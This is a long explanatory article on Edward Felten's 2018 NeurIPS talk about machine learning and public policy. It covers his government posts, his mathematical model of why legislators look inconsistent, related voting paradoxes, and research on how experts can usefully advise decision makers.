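# Edward Felten's NeurIPS 2018 talk on machine learning and public policy

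## How the talk came about, 2011 to 2018

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, gave the talk "Machine Learning Meets Public Policy: What to Expect and How to Cope" in Montreal on 4 December 2018. He spoke at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading annual conference on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which software derives its rules from data. Felten had by then spent about three years in US government posts. He explained to researchers why legislators can look irrational to a scientist, then advised them on how to work with legislators anyway.

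NeurIPS published the slides, and its *NIPS 2018 Events with Videos* (2018) lists a recording. Most slides hold only a few words, so they show the order of the argument and its key phrases but omit much of what Felten said to connect them. The fullest account of those connecting words is a write-up by Packt Hub, a technical publisher's news site, which quotes Felten at some length. Axios' *AI makers get political* has shorter quotations. Both include a sentence about the people whose lives researchers are going to change, in almost the same words, which is some evidence that the two reporters quoted Felten accurately.

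### Two spells in government

Felten had fought public battles over technology long before taking a government job. Princeton University's *Returning from Washington, Felten seeks dialogue between technology and policy* (2017) describes his testimony against Microsoft over web browsers and his fights with the recording industry over copyright controls and with voting machine companies over security. He was influencing policy from outside government, by finding flaws, publishing them and testifying. From 2011 to 2012 he worked inside it as the first chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that protects consumers and polices unfair business practices.

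In August 2013, Felten discussed the lessons of that job in *Dr. Felten Goes To Washington*, a keynote at the USENIX Security conference for computer security researchers. He said the truth was more complicated than technologists' frequent complaint that government is broken and policymakers are clueless. He promised to explain how to work with officials, why more technologists should spend time in public service, and "why legislative strategy is NP-complete" (a computer scientist's term for a class of problems that no known method always solves quickly).

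The abstract covers most of the 2018 talk, five years earlier, but does not mention AI. One point was nearly reversed by 2018. In 2013 Felten set out to show why it can be "perfectly fine" for policymakers not to understand how the Internet works. In Montreal he presented the familiar complaint that it is not okay to be ignorant of the Internet, then showed a slide with the same complaint about ignorance of government.

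Felten developed the argument early, while at a consumer protection agency, and first presented it to security researchers. Its core therefore doesn't depend on machine learning being special or on any forecast of how far AI will advance.

The second spell began in May 2015, when Felten became deputy US chief technology officer at the White House, and lasted 20 months. Speaking at Princeton in February 2017, he described the office as a team of policy advisers whose job was "to make words, to give advice, and to be instigators", according to The Daily Princetonian's *U. prof Felten discusses role as deputy CTO at White House*. Its mission also included getting more technical experts into government. Most of its staff came from companies, universities and other agencies for a couple of years.

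Felten arrived just as the government was responding to the theft of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, and he expected to spend more time on cybersecurity than he did. AI and machine learning probably took more of his time than anything else. He told Princeton University that he was "the quarterback" of the administration's AI initiative, which meant running public workshops, briefing officials, setting up a group to coordinate the agencies, and producing reports.

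### The reports of autumn 2016

Felten gave three motives for the reports. Companies such as Google and IBM were calling AI the most important subject they worked on. Researchers were describing machines that could do things, such as recognising images, that people 15 or 20 years earlier had expected only in the distant future. Public figures including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had raised the possibility that humans might build a superhuman machine and lose control of it. Officials felt they should look into all this and work out what it meant for the government's own missions.

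The first report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in October 2016. The council coordinates science policy across the federal agencies, and Felten co-chaired the subcommittee that developed the report. Five public workshops preceded it between late May and early July, in Washington, D.C., Seattle, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and New York. More than 2,000 people attended in person, and a call for written comments brought 161 responses.

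Most commenters thought broad regulation of AI research or practice was inadvisable "at this time". The council likewise wanted regulators to start from existing rules, such as those for cars or aircraft, and ask whether AI called for changes. It thought AI with a person's full range of abilities was at least decades away, and argued that the right policies for the coming years were almost the same whether or not fears about superhuman machines were justified.

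One recommendation makes a similar case to the Montreal talk. In 2016, the council told agencies to bring in technical experts at a senior level when they set rules for products that use AI, and to ensure there were enough technical "seats at the table". Felten's subcommittee was behind that request, and in his talk two years later he asked technical people to take those seats.

The second report, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), followed on 20 December. Staff from five White House offices, including Felten's, wrote it to address the effects of AI on jobs. Researchers' estimates of the share of jobs under threat over the next decade or two ranged from 9 to 47 percent. That range was too wide to show how many jobs would be lost, but the staff were more confident that lower-paid and less-educated workers would bear the losses.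 They recommended investing in AI, educating people for the new jobs, and helping workers through the change with measures such as stronger unemployment insurance. They concluded that how widely Americans shared the gains would depend on public policy as well as the technology.

In an April 2017 interview, after returning to Princeton, Felten said that AI was a transformative technology like the internet and mobile computing, and that much of its impact was still to come. He also warned, as he would again in Montreal, that if scientists and engineers stay away, "the decisions are still going to get made", but without the full input they need.

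### What was new in 2018

Felten had already made his case to security researchers, students and officials. At NeurIPS he could reach many of the people who were building the technology. Registrations had risen from 5,000 in 2016 to 8,000 in 2017, and the first 2,000 tickets for 2018 sold out in 12 minutes (VentureBeat, 2018). The meeting had begun as a gathering for researchers on biological and artificial neural networks, but by 2018 companies such as Google, Facebook and Tesla were recruiting there with elaborate parties.

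Felten spoke from 8:30 to 9:20 on the Tuesday morning, before the first research papers of the main programme. According to the NeurIPS schedule (2018), the other invited speakers that week were Laura Gomez, Michael Levin, Joelle Pineau, Ayanna Howard, David Spiegelhalter and Kunle Olukotun, whose subjects ranged from diversity in the technology industry to computation in living tissue. NeurIPS's *NIPS 2018 Workshop book* (2018) also lists Felten as one of nine organisers of a smaller event at the end of the week, a workshop on ethical, social and governance issues in AI.

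Governments were also paying closer attention to machine learning. In the abstract of *Machine Learning Meets Public Policy* (2018), Felten told researchers that policymakers had noticed the field and were "starting to formulate laws and regulations". On the morning of his talk, in the same city, the Université de Montréal unveiled the Montréal Declaration, a set of ethical guidelines for AI, after more than a year of consultation with citizens, experts and policymakers, as described in Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The ceremony started at 8:30, according to CIRANO, a research centre that helped to organise it, so people who went to Felten's talk missed the opening.

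Technology workers had meanwhile started to act on their own. In April 2018, Shane and Wakabayashi reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that more than 3,100 Google employees had signed a letter against a military programme that used AI to interpret video and might improve the targeting of drone strikes. By 20 June about 4,000 had signed, and Google had said it would not seek to renew the contract (Fortune, 2018). *Microsoft employees protest work with ICE, as tech industry mobilizes over immigration* (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre) records that more than 100 Microsoft employees asked their company that month to stop working with the US immigration enforcement agency, with which it had a $19.4 million contract. On 22 June, *Amazon Employees Want Jeff Bezos to Stop Selling Rekognition to Law Enforcement* (Gray, 2018) described a similar letter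 at Amazon about facial recognition.

Axios connected these petitions with the talk, but Felten's slides do not mention them. A petition puts pressure on an employer, and works as long as the employer is afraid of losing staff. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, found that Google was much less afraid of this by May 2026, when around a thousand people had signed a letter against a new Pentagon contract and management had stood by the deal. Felten was instead pointing researchers towards the government, which sets the rules the customer must follow.

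### The opening case

Early in *Machine Learning Meets Public Policy*, Felten showed a slide quoting Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who in January 2018 called AI "more profound than electricity or fire". Whether or not a listener agrees with Pichai, people in the field who make such claims have little reason to object when legislators take them seriously.

According to Packt Hub, Felten described law as a living system that people adapt to changing conditions, rather than something written once for all cases. If AI is going to change everything, we should expect it to change the law too. Packt Hub also cites a remark by the legal scholar Ryan Calo, made in a *Wall Street Journal* debate, that proponents of AI often predict a total transformation yet want legal institutions left alone. The article does not attribute the remark to Felten, but Calo's is the bluntest statement of the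 inconsistency Felten was pointing out.

Felten wrote on his slide that the people affected by AI and machine learning "deserve some say" in how the technology is used. According to Packt Hub, he went further in speech, saying that anyone who believes in a fundamentally democratic society should accept that the public gets a say in which changes happen at all, not only in how people use the technology. This is a much more demanding claim, because it would limit what researchers can invent, while a say in use alone would leave them free to invent whatever they like.

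Last, a slide with two short sentences: "Decisions will be made. What is our role in the decisions?"

The last step doesn't follow from the one before it. If affected people deserve a say, that is a reason to give power to the public and its representatives, but not to give machine learning researchers more influence than anyone else. A researcher could accept everything up to this point and conclude that the decent thing is to stay out of the way. To conclude that researchers should participate, Felten also needs the premise that their knowledge leads to better decisions. The abstract makes this claim, stating that constructive engagement "will lead to better outcomes for the field, for governments, and for society".

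In the 2017 interview, Felten's main example in support of that premise was HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance website, which a small team of engineers rescued within a few months of its disastrous launch. The rescue shows that engineers can repair a website, but writing a statute is a different kind of work. The Royal Society (2018), Britain's national academy of sciences, gave a more modest reason in its post on the talk. Stories about the future of AI shape what policymakers read and hear, whether or not the stories are true, and researchers can tie the debate to what the technology does. This reason seems easier to defend, because it requires only that researchers know more about machine learning than the other people a legislator is likely to hear from.

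### How people heard it

Axios presented the talk as a scolding. It wrote that Felten "chided" and "admonished" the audience, "banged the war drum", and accused AI experts of hiding in their basements and "in effect playing God" by deciding which technology to release. None of these phrases appears in the article as a direct quotation from Felten. His quoted words are firm but much calmer, such as his statement that researchers have "a duty to be more active and more constructive" in public life.

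The Royal Society took the same duty from the talk and presented it as professional guidance, calling for dialogue with policymakers, researchers in government posts, and careers that reward such work. It had its own reasons to like the message, since it already ran a scheme pairing researchers with parliamentarians and placed others in government departments for three to nine months. Its account is still closer in tone to the slides and the abstract than Axios's is.

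Püttmann (2018), who attended the conference, gave the talk a few lines in *NeurIPS 2018*, a blog post comparing the conference with those of economists. The post interpreted the talk still more narrowly, as advice to ask decision makers what they want and then offer them options that fit. It did not mention duty or democracy. Naver Labs Europe's *The Thirty-second Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* mistakenly combined Felten's two government jobs, describing him as deputy chief technology officer at the Federal Trade Commission.

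Axios, Packt Hub and the Royal Society all wrote approvingly of the talk, and none records an objection from the audience, so their accounts are poor evidence of whether it persuaded anyone who did not already agree. Of the three, only Axios mentions the talk's most unusual part, a mathematical model of democracy that Felten showed on screen, and it refers readers to the slides for the details.

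## Why legislators look inconsistent: the model in the talk

Felten wrote on his slides that democracy is "an algorithm for resolving disagreements", and that neither democracy nor politics is a search for truth. He praised this algorithm in a programmer's terms. No question is undecidable, because people can vote on anything. Every question takes "O(1) time", meaning the time needed does not grow with the size of the problem. A vote on going to war takes no longer to count than a vote on naming a post office. Voters also do not need to settle the underlying facts or agree on a coherent explanation of the result.

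To many scientists, individual legislators seem "logically inconsistent" and "indifferent to truth". Felten said that politicians behave that way for a reason, which he explained with a small mathematical model.

### Three voters and two bills

The model starts with a list of independent proposals, each a single measure that a voter can be for or against. A bill is any set of these proposals. Each voter has a utility function that measures how much they gain (positive) or lose (negative) from a bill. A voter supports a bill if its utility to them is above zero, and the bill passes if a majority supports it. Felten also assumed that if two bills have no proposals in common, a voter's utility from both together is the sum of the utilities from each.

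A voter who supports both bills must then support the combination, since two positive numbers have a positive sum. Felten next showed the matching statement about the whole electorate, that if two bills each pass then their combination passes, under the label "Theorem". On the following slide the label had become "Non-Theorem". Three voters are enough to refute it:

| Voter | B1 | B2 | B1 and B2 combined |
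|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Bob | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Charlie | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Result | passes 2–1 | passes 2–1 | fails 1–2 |

Alice and Charlie pass B1, while Bob and Charlie pass B2. Alice would lose more from B2 than she gains from B1, and Bob would lose more from B1 than he gains from B2. Both therefore reject the combination, even though nobody has changed their mind or made a mistake.

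Felten then divided the voters into districts, each with one representative, who supports a bill if and only if most constituents do. If Alice, Bob and Charlie make up a district, their representative votes for B1, votes for B2, and votes against a bill containing both. An observer who treats these votes as one person's opinions will find no set of utilities that fits them, because each vote follows the majority of constituents.

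"Logically inconsistent" is still a little strong. A family may be happy to have either a dog or a cat but dread having both. This pattern is irrational only if the person's utilities add up, and Felten ruled out that explanation by making the proposals independent.

His other conclusion was that the legislator "doesn't care about the facts". This follows directly from Felten's assumption that only constituents' wishes decide a representative's vote. Suppose B1 bans a chemical, and Alice supports the ban because she wrongly believes the chemical is poisonous. The 1 in the table already reflects her mistake, and a representative who knows the chemical isn't poisonous still votes for the ban. In this model, facts can affect a vote only by changing what constituents want.

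### The Amendment Problem

Felten had promised in his 2013 keynote to explain why legislative strategy is NP-complete, and in Montreal he stated the problem precisely. Given a bill and a list of amendments that don't overlap, the problem is to decide whether you can add some of the amendments so that the amended bill passes. He called this the Amendment Problem and wrote "NP-complete!" under it, but the slides don't include a proof.

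A short proof of NP-completeness is possible, though it may not be the one Felten had in mind. Solutions must be quick to check, and they are, since checking one only requires adding up each voter's utilities and counting the votes. The problem must also be at least as hard as one already known to be NP-complete. A convenient choice is subset sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list of positive whole numbers add up to exactly a target T.

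Each number a on the list becomes an amendment, and there are three voters. Voter 1 values the original bill at 1 − 2T and each amendment at 2a. Voter 2 values the bill at 2T + 1 and each amendment at −2a. Voter 3 loses from the bill and every amendment and always votes no, so the amended bill passes only if Voters 1 and 2 both support it.

Let S be the sum of the numbers whose amendments go into the bill. Voter 1's total is 1 + 2(S − T), which is positive only if S is at least T. Voter 2's total is 1 + 2(T − S), which is positive only if S is at most T. Both voters are satisfied only when S equals T, so a fast method for the Amendment Problem would also give a fast method for subset sum.

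With the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and a target of 9, Voter 1 starts at −17 and Voter 2 at 19. Adding the amendments for 3 and 6 moves both to 1, and the bill passes. With a target of 10, no combination of amendments passes the bill. The nearest sums are 9, which leaves Voter 1 at −1, and 11, which leaves Voter 2 at −1.

This proof depends on large numbers, because when the numbers are small, a computer can solve subset sum quickly by keeping a list of the totals it can reach. But large numbers aren't essential to the difficulty. *How to Put Through Your Agenda in Collective Binary Decisions* (Alon, Bredereck and colleagues, 2013) studies a leader who wants a package that includes some favourite proposals and that a strict majority will accept. Every proposal has the same weight, so voters accept a package if they support more than half of its proposals. The problem is still NP-complete, although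 it becomes manageable if there are few voters or few proposals.

NP-completeness concerns only the worst case, so a typical bill in a real legislature may still be easy to work out. Twenty amendments allow about a million combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly if it is given the legislators' utilities. Learning those utilities is probably the bigger obstacle, since legislators have reasons to bluff about what they would accept.

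Two studies show that computational difficulty can be a poor guide to whether someone can manipulate a vote in practice. *Bundling Attacks in Judgment Aggregation* (Alon, Falik and colleagues, 2013) studies a chairperson who groups issues into bundles to get a preferred result. Finding the right bundles is computationally hard in the worst case. Yet if each judge has at least an even chance of agreeing with the chair on each issue, a grouping that gives the chair everything almost always exists, and an efficient method finds it. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues) examines two common procedures for which it is computationally easy to work out how to control the result through the agenda, but finds that such control is typically impossible with real voting data.

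The Amendment Problem supports a modest defence of legislators. A leader who has found a deal can prove it by holding the vote, but there is no known short way to prove that no deal exists. So when legislators fail to find a compromise, that is weak evidence that they are incompetent.

After the Amendment Problem, Felten showed the name of Ted Stevens, the Alaska senator whom technologists mocked for calling the internet "a series of tubes". The slides give no reason for including him, but Stevens had spent four decades in the Senate and was presumably much better at this kind of problem than the people who mocked him.

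### What the model leaves out

Felten wrote that the real world is "even more complicated" because, among other reasons, voters are not self-consistent, legislators make deals, and administrative agencies answer to voters only indirectly.

Suppose that Alice, Bob and Charlie are legislators who can make deals. Without a deal, both bills pass in separate votes, and Alice and Bob each end up with −1. They can do better if Alice agrees to vote against B1, which Bob hates, and Bob agrees to vote against B2. Both bills then fail, and Alice and Bob each end up with 0. The separate votes now agree with the combined vote, so the legislature as a whole looks consistent. But Alice has voted against a bill she likes, so she looks irrational to anyone who doesn't know about the deal.

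Independence is a harder assumption to defend. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) cites evidence that voters' preferences on different issues are independent more often than not. But it also describes legislatures as dealing with "highly nonseparable issues", such as hiring teachers and raising the taxes to pay them. If a legislator supports hiring the teachers, and supports the taxes only if the teachers are hired, the link between the two issues explains the votes without a paradox.

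### Older paradoxes and bundled bills

Felten's table closely resembles Anscombe's paradox. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, illustrate the paradox with five voters and three measures. Three voters each want a different single measure, and the other two want all three. Each measure therefore has three supporters out of five, but a package of all three loses 3–2 because the single-measure voters each dislike two of its parts. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) notes that the majority view on every issue can even lose to its exact opposite. In the related Ostrogorski paradox, people vote for the party they agree with on more issues, and the winning party holds the minority view on every issue.

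The discursive dilemma has a similar form but concerns judgments instead of wishes. Suppose three judges decide whether a defendant broke a binding contract. One thinks the contract was binding and the defendant broke it, another thinks it was binding but not broken, and the third thinks it was broken but not binding. A majority thinks the contract was binding and a majority thinks it was broken, yet a majority finds the defendant not liable. Pigozzi (2005), in *Two aggregation paradoxes in social decision making*, compared this dilemma with Ostrogorski's paradox and noted that both arise in groups whose members are each consistent.

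Constantinescu and Wattenhofer also note that Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if, averaged over the issues, at least three-quarters of voters side with the majority. That rule counts every issue equally, and Felten's model does not. When some issues matter much more to voters than others, voters can reject a package even if a large majority supports each proposal in it. For example, ten voters might consider ten proposals, with each voter gaining 1 from nine of them and losing 10 from the remaining one, which is different for each voter. Every proposal would pass 9–1, but the package of all ten would fail 0–10 because each voter would lose 1 overall.

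Jones and colleagues give an example very like Felten's, about ordering a pizza. Three herbivores, three carnivores and an omnivore vote 6–1 against a pizza with every topping, then 4–3 for the meat toppings and 4–3 for the vegetables. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, they simulated groups with random preferences and split each bundle at random into two. In roughly 3 to 9 percent of cases, depending on the numbers of voters and issues, both halves got the opposite result from the whole.

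This result is far easier to produce on purpose. The same authors built 1,000 imaginary committees of 31 people from the answers to a 2020 survey of American voters, covering 11 issues. They assumed that the person bundling the issues knew every member's views and opposed the majority on every issue. In all 1,000 committees, this person could defeat the majority on most of the issues, usually seven or eight, and in one committee on ten. Felten presented inconsistency as an innocent product of counting votes, but whoever writes the bills can exploit it.

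These numbers probably overstate the danger. A real committee chair knows less, and real members can bargain or demand separate votes. The sample also excludes every respondent who was neutral on any of the 11 issues, which cut the pool from 8,280 people to 844 with unusually definite opinions.

In *Why Trump's 'One Big Beautiful Bill' Is Bad for Democracy* (January 2025), Jones and Christakis applied the research to the president-elect's plan for a single package on immigration, energy and tax. They warned that a voter who cares deeply about tax cuts might accept several unwelcome measures to get them. This is plausible, but their simulations did not test it because they gave every issue equal weight. Felten's model fits the warning better because it uses unequal utilities.

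### Do legislators follow their constituents?

Felten's explanation depends on representatives voting as most of their constituents wish. Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, tested this with state laws that citizens had challenged in referendums. Voters decided on the same law the legislature had passed, so he could compare each legislator's vote with the result in their district. Across 4,192 votes on 33 laws in 10 states, the two matched 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin.

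People rarely organise a referendum against a law that everyone likes, so the figure is probably higher for ordinary laws. The figure was 80 percent for the laws that voters upheld and 49 percent for those they repealed.

The results on motive damage the model more. Votes matched the district's opinion 93 percent of the time when the legislator's ideology agreed with it, but only 28 percent of the time when the two conflicted. Legislators in closely contested districts were no more likely to follow their constituents, and those who could run again were no more likely to do so than those barred by term limits. Ignorance of local opinion doesn't explain much of this either. In 2000 Alaska's legislature passed a law allowing a form of wolf hunting that the state's voters had banned less than four years earlier. Voters rejected the law in 29 of 40 House districts.

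Constituents still had some influence. Matsusaka estimated that a legislator ideologically opposed to a law had a 20 percent chance of voting for it when 40 percent of the district favoured it, and a 50 percent chance when 60 percent did. But a single person with additive utilities cannot produce the pattern in Felten's table, so a legislator who mostly follows one settled ideology should not often produce it. If such a legislator looks inconsistent, deals and party pressure are better explanations.

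An experiment in New Mexico also supports Felten. Before a special session of the state legislature in summer 2008, the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals. They sent the results for each district to a randomly chosen half of the legislators, who then voted with their constituents much more often than the other half. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the data to allow for legislators sharing the results with colleagues, and estimated that the total effect was about twice as large as first reported. *Models, Methods and Network Topology* (2016) explains that this reanalysis modelled the information as spreading between legislators with similar ideologies.

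The two sets of findings are compatible. The New Mexico legislators received new information on a specific spending question, on which many may have had no strong view, while Matsusaka's sample consists of laws controversial enough to provoke a referendum. Felten's rule seems to describe legislators fairly well when they have no firm position and badly when they do.

### Can majorities find the truth?

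The claim that democracy is not a search for truth also faces an old mathematical objection, the jury theorem of Nicolas de Condorcet, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* names as one of the field's two 18th-century pioneers. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each of three voters independently has a 60 percent chance of finding it. All three are right 21.6 percent of the time, and exactly two are right 43.2 percent of the time, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. With 101 such voters the figure is about 98 percent, so under these assumptions voting is a very good way to search for truth.

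The assumptions are demanding. If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2 percent of the time, and adding more voters lowers that figure further. Voters who all get their information from the same source are not independent.

Another defence of democratic reasoning doesn't assume independence. In *The New Libertarian Elitists*, Farrell, Mercier and Schwartzberg argue that people are biased and lazy when they defend their own views but good at finding flaws in other people's. In the right conditions, a group that argues can therefore do better than its average member on tasks from medical diagnosis to mathematics. Those conditions include a small group and some shared purpose, and a legislature can't always provide either.

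The best reply on Felten's behalf is that Alice, Bob and Charlie don't disagree about any fact. B1 is good for Alice and bad for Bob, and both of them know it. There is no right answer for a majority to find, so the jury theorem does not apply. The three still need a way to decide. Farrell and colleagues themselves describe democracy as a system for "structuring, containing, and ideally extracting value from disagreements", which is close to Felten's phrase.

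That reply works only when the disagreement is purely about interests or values. As the Royal Society noted in its post on the talk, policymakers may find both values and evidence in dispute. How much Alice gains from B1 depends partly on what B1 will do, and she can be wrong about that. Counting her vote doesn't correct the mistake, but the hearings, advice and argument before the vote might. Those are also part of democracy, and Felten was asking researchers to get involved in them.

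## How experts should advise decision makers: the talk's second half

After the voting model, Felten turned to what researchers should do about it, starting with the slogan "It's not okay to not know how the Internet works." The slogan dates from the fight over the Stop Online Piracy Act, a bill against online copyright infringement that a committee of the US House of Representatives debated in December 2011. According to Truthout, one member after another said they were not "a nerd" or a "tech expert", and some seemed proud of it. Techdirt's *Dear Congress, It's No Longer OK To Not Know How The Internet Works* (2011), which took its title from an article by the journalist Joshua Kopstein, criticized, among others, Congressman Mel Watt, who said he didn't understand the technology and then said he didn't believe the internet engineers who warned against the bill.

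Felten's next slide reversed the complaint: "It's not okay to not know how government works." This line wasn't new either. Three days after Kopstein's article appeared, Marx (2011), in the mailing-list message *SOPA*, answered a link to it with a link to a blog post called "Dear Internet: It's No Longer OK to Not Know How Congress Works". According to an extract in *Saved (Public Feed)*, a page of bookmarks, the post's reasoning was that voting out bad members and electing new ones had not improved Congress, so it was better to educate whoever was there, along with the professionals around them.

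Felten did not want legislators to become engineers. In a keynote in Boston on 12 June 2012 (*Keynote Address*, 2012), while still at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), he placed officials on a "cluelessness scale". IT World Canada's news report *Expert* gives the fullest account of the talk. Officials at level zero are not experts but can find experts and work with them. At level one they recognise experts but can't work with them, at level two they can't tell real experts from fake ones, and at level three they don't realise that expertise exists.

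Felten wanted a general decision maker to be at level zero, so he could say in 2013 that not understanding the internet can be "perfectly fine". By this standard, Watt could be forgiven for his ignorance but not for dismissing the engineers.

### Three ways to give bad advice

The first approach Felten rejected in Montreal was "just the facts", in which the expert supplies technical information and the official decides. In 2012 he said everyone feels good about this arrangement because the expert avoids politics and the official gets to be in charge. But officials also need to know which facts matter and how much. Experts usually judge that from long experience, and Felten said "you can't transfer your intuition."

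The second was to "dictate the decision". In 2012 Felten objected that officials find this overbearing and stop listening. In Montreal he wrote "Who elected you?", which is a better objection because it applies even when officials do listen. A cryptographer may know exactly how a police backdoor would weaken a phone, but has no special authority to say how much security the public should give up to make police work easier.

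The last approach was to "download your brain", or tell the official everything. In the 2012 version, "just the facts" tends to turn into this, because a few facts aren't enough and the expert keeps adding more until the official has far too much to absorb.

Jonathan Mayer, a computer scientist who had worked at the Federal Communications Commission and in a senator's office, saw dozens of academics fail in these ways. In an article for the Hewlett Foundation, Gaynor quotes him describing leading researchers who came to Washington, gave something like a conference talk, and left believing they had achieved something. Others sent an office their latest paper and never followed up. "Pretty much no one here in Washington reads academic papers," Mayer said. Some researchers filed their comments in the wrong docket, the official file for a particular decision.

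### Asking first

Felten's alternative was to "be useful". He first wrote this as "your knowledge + their preferences", then changed the second part to "their knowledge and preferences" on the next slide. The correction matters because it means that officials contribute knowledge as well as goals.

In *How to Talk so Policymakers Will Listen*, the computer scientist Landau gives a good example of what officials know. She was briefing congressional staff on the security risks of a 2007 surveillance law. A congressman who seemed absorbed in his email looked up when she mentioned that the system could mix purely domestic communications with foreign ones. "Guys, this is really important," he told the room. He had seen at once that this was the most serious political problem, though it was not the most serious security risk.

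The procedure therefore starts with questions. In 2012 Felten compared it to helping a friend from out of town choose a restaurant. Asking about the budget, whether your friend has a car, and whether the meal is for pleasure or just to eat something is more helpful than describing every restaurant you know or announcing where your friend will eat. If there are forty restaurants and each answer rules out half of those remaining, three questions leave five.

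The expert then uses the answers to "structure the decision space", which means setting out the remaining options and the consequences of each. The official still makes the choice, but no longer needs to become an expert to do so.

Advising an official usually takes more than one conversation. According to Packt Hub, Felten called the process a "multi-round protocol", a computer science term for an exchange in which each message depends on the previous replies. An official who learns that their favourite option is expensive may reveal a concern that nobody had mentioned. Officials also have good reasons to be guarded with a stranger, so their later answers are likely to be more honest. The last slide on the procedure reads "engagement over time" and "mutual trust".

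This is much more than Felten had asked of researchers three years earlier. According to the abstract of Felten and Soltani (2015), *How Security Research Can Impact Policy*, technologists needed only a basic understanding of law and policy and the ability to communicate clearly, besides their technical knowledge.

Landau gives similar advice after 25 years of policy work. She recommends finding out what each policymaker cares about, fitting the argument to it, and offering an alternative to any plan you oppose. When police wanted technology companies to make encrypted communications easier to wiretap, she and her colleagues proposed that investigators hack into particular suspects' devices instead.

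Landau's best-known rule is that "facts are 10% of the equation", because one terrorist attack can transform the politics of an issue while the technology stays the same. But one of her own stories suggests that the right fact can matter much more. In 2006 a senator was planning a bill to help the FBI extend a wiretapping law to internet phone calls. Landau and her colleagues had drawn a diagram of one such call between two travellers, which passed through so many companies that the one with the wiretap order might never carry the conversation. A Senate aide told her the diagram had shown the office that the problem was harder than it had thought, and the bill would wait until after the election. The senator lost, and the bill never appeared. The diagram worked because it helped the office with a decision it already faced, whether to introduce the bill.

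### Drones and self-driving cars

Felten gave a longer example in his interview with Gaynor, not in the Montreal talk. It shows how the approaches differ in practice.

US aviation laws were written for expensive aircraft with trained pilots on board. When cheap drones arrived, the Federal Aviation Administration began applying those laws to them, and companies and hobbyists complained that this was needlessly burdensome. The agency worried that drones would hit planes or fall on crowds. According to Felten, the two sides were slow to agree because nobody involved understood both.

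Suppose a drone engineer went to see the agency. An engineer who gave "just the facts" would hand over figures on weight, range and battery life, and leave officials to work out what these meant for a passenger jet. One who dictated the decision would tell them to exempt small drones. One who gave a brain dump would include the control software. An engineer following Felten's advice would ask which accidents worried the agency most, then return with a few possible rules, such as limits on weight, height or flights near airports. For each rule, the engineer would estimate how many accidents it would prevent and how many useful flights it would stop.

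The makers of self-driving cars came closer to this. Their regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, exists to reduce road deaths, and Felten noted that every conversation about car safety begins with the 36,000 people killed each year. The companies argued from the start that their technology would reduce that number in the long run, so everyone could agree on the goal and discuss how to reach it. Both the Obama and Trump administrations published policies that Gaynor describes as forward-looking.

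The technologies may explain more of the difference between the two cases than the quality of the advice does. A self-driving car might prevent the accidents its regulator worries about, whereas a drone mostly adds new ones, so even a perfect conversation would not have given drone companies an equally attractive offer. The self-driving car companies were also making a prediction about their own product, and they stood to profit if officials believed it.

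### Trials with mayors and members of Congress

Experiments offer a fairer test. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues studied 1,818 Brazilian mayors attending a convention in 2016. They invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about research on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter explained what such letters contain and how well they had worked in earlier trials, then took questions. About 38 percent of the invited mayors came.

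Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers phoned the municipalities to ask whether they were using reminders. Of the municipalities that had not been invited, 31.7 percent were. The researchers estimated that attending the session raised the chance by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could plausibly be from about zero to 21 points. They took the difference between all invited and all uninvited municipalities, roughly 4 points, and scaled it up to account for the invited mayors who did not attend.

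A companion experiment with 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, measured beliefs instead of policies. Participants gave up part of an experimental budget, worth about $36 on average, to learn what a study of early childhood programmes had found. They moved their estimates towards the results, and moved them further when the study was large. About a quarter didn't change their estimates, but on average the officials did not favour findings that confirmed what they already thought.

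A short presentation of facts apparently changed policy here, but Hjort and colleagues had already done much of what Felten recommends, so the result is weaker evidence against him than it first seems. They knew from focus groups that mayors wanted more tax revenue, and they chose a cheap, uncontroversial way to raise it. They supplied a sample letter and worked through an association that the mayors trusted. They also acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. The trial shows that facts can be enough when they are chosen to fit what the decision maker wants. It provides little evidence about issues on which mayors disagree.

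*Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, by Crowley, Scott and colleagues, reports a trial that comes closer to comparing Felten's method with the one he rejected. The trial involved 96 offices in the US Congress and 226 researchers, and concerned policy on children and families. Some offices, chosen at random, received publicly available research materials, which is roughly "just the facts". For the others, trained staff asked what the office was working on and what evidence it needed, then arranged meetings with researchers who had the relevant expertise. They hoped the offices would keep coming back with questions.

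After about six months, the offices with this support valued research for understanding issues 7 percent more than the other offices did. They were no more likely to value it for deciding on a particular policy or defending a position they already held. The difference was clearer in the bills they introduced on children and families. About 23 percent more of the supported offices introduced bills that referred to research, and about 21 percent fewer introduced bills that did not. The number of offices introducing bills on children and families did not differ between the two groups.

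This is encouraging for Felten but limited. The trial did not measure whether any law improved, and a bill that mentions research can still be bad. Congressional aides, not members, answered the survey, and the team that evaluated the programme also ran it. Because the supported offices received questions, meetings and follow-up together, the trial can't show which of these mattered.

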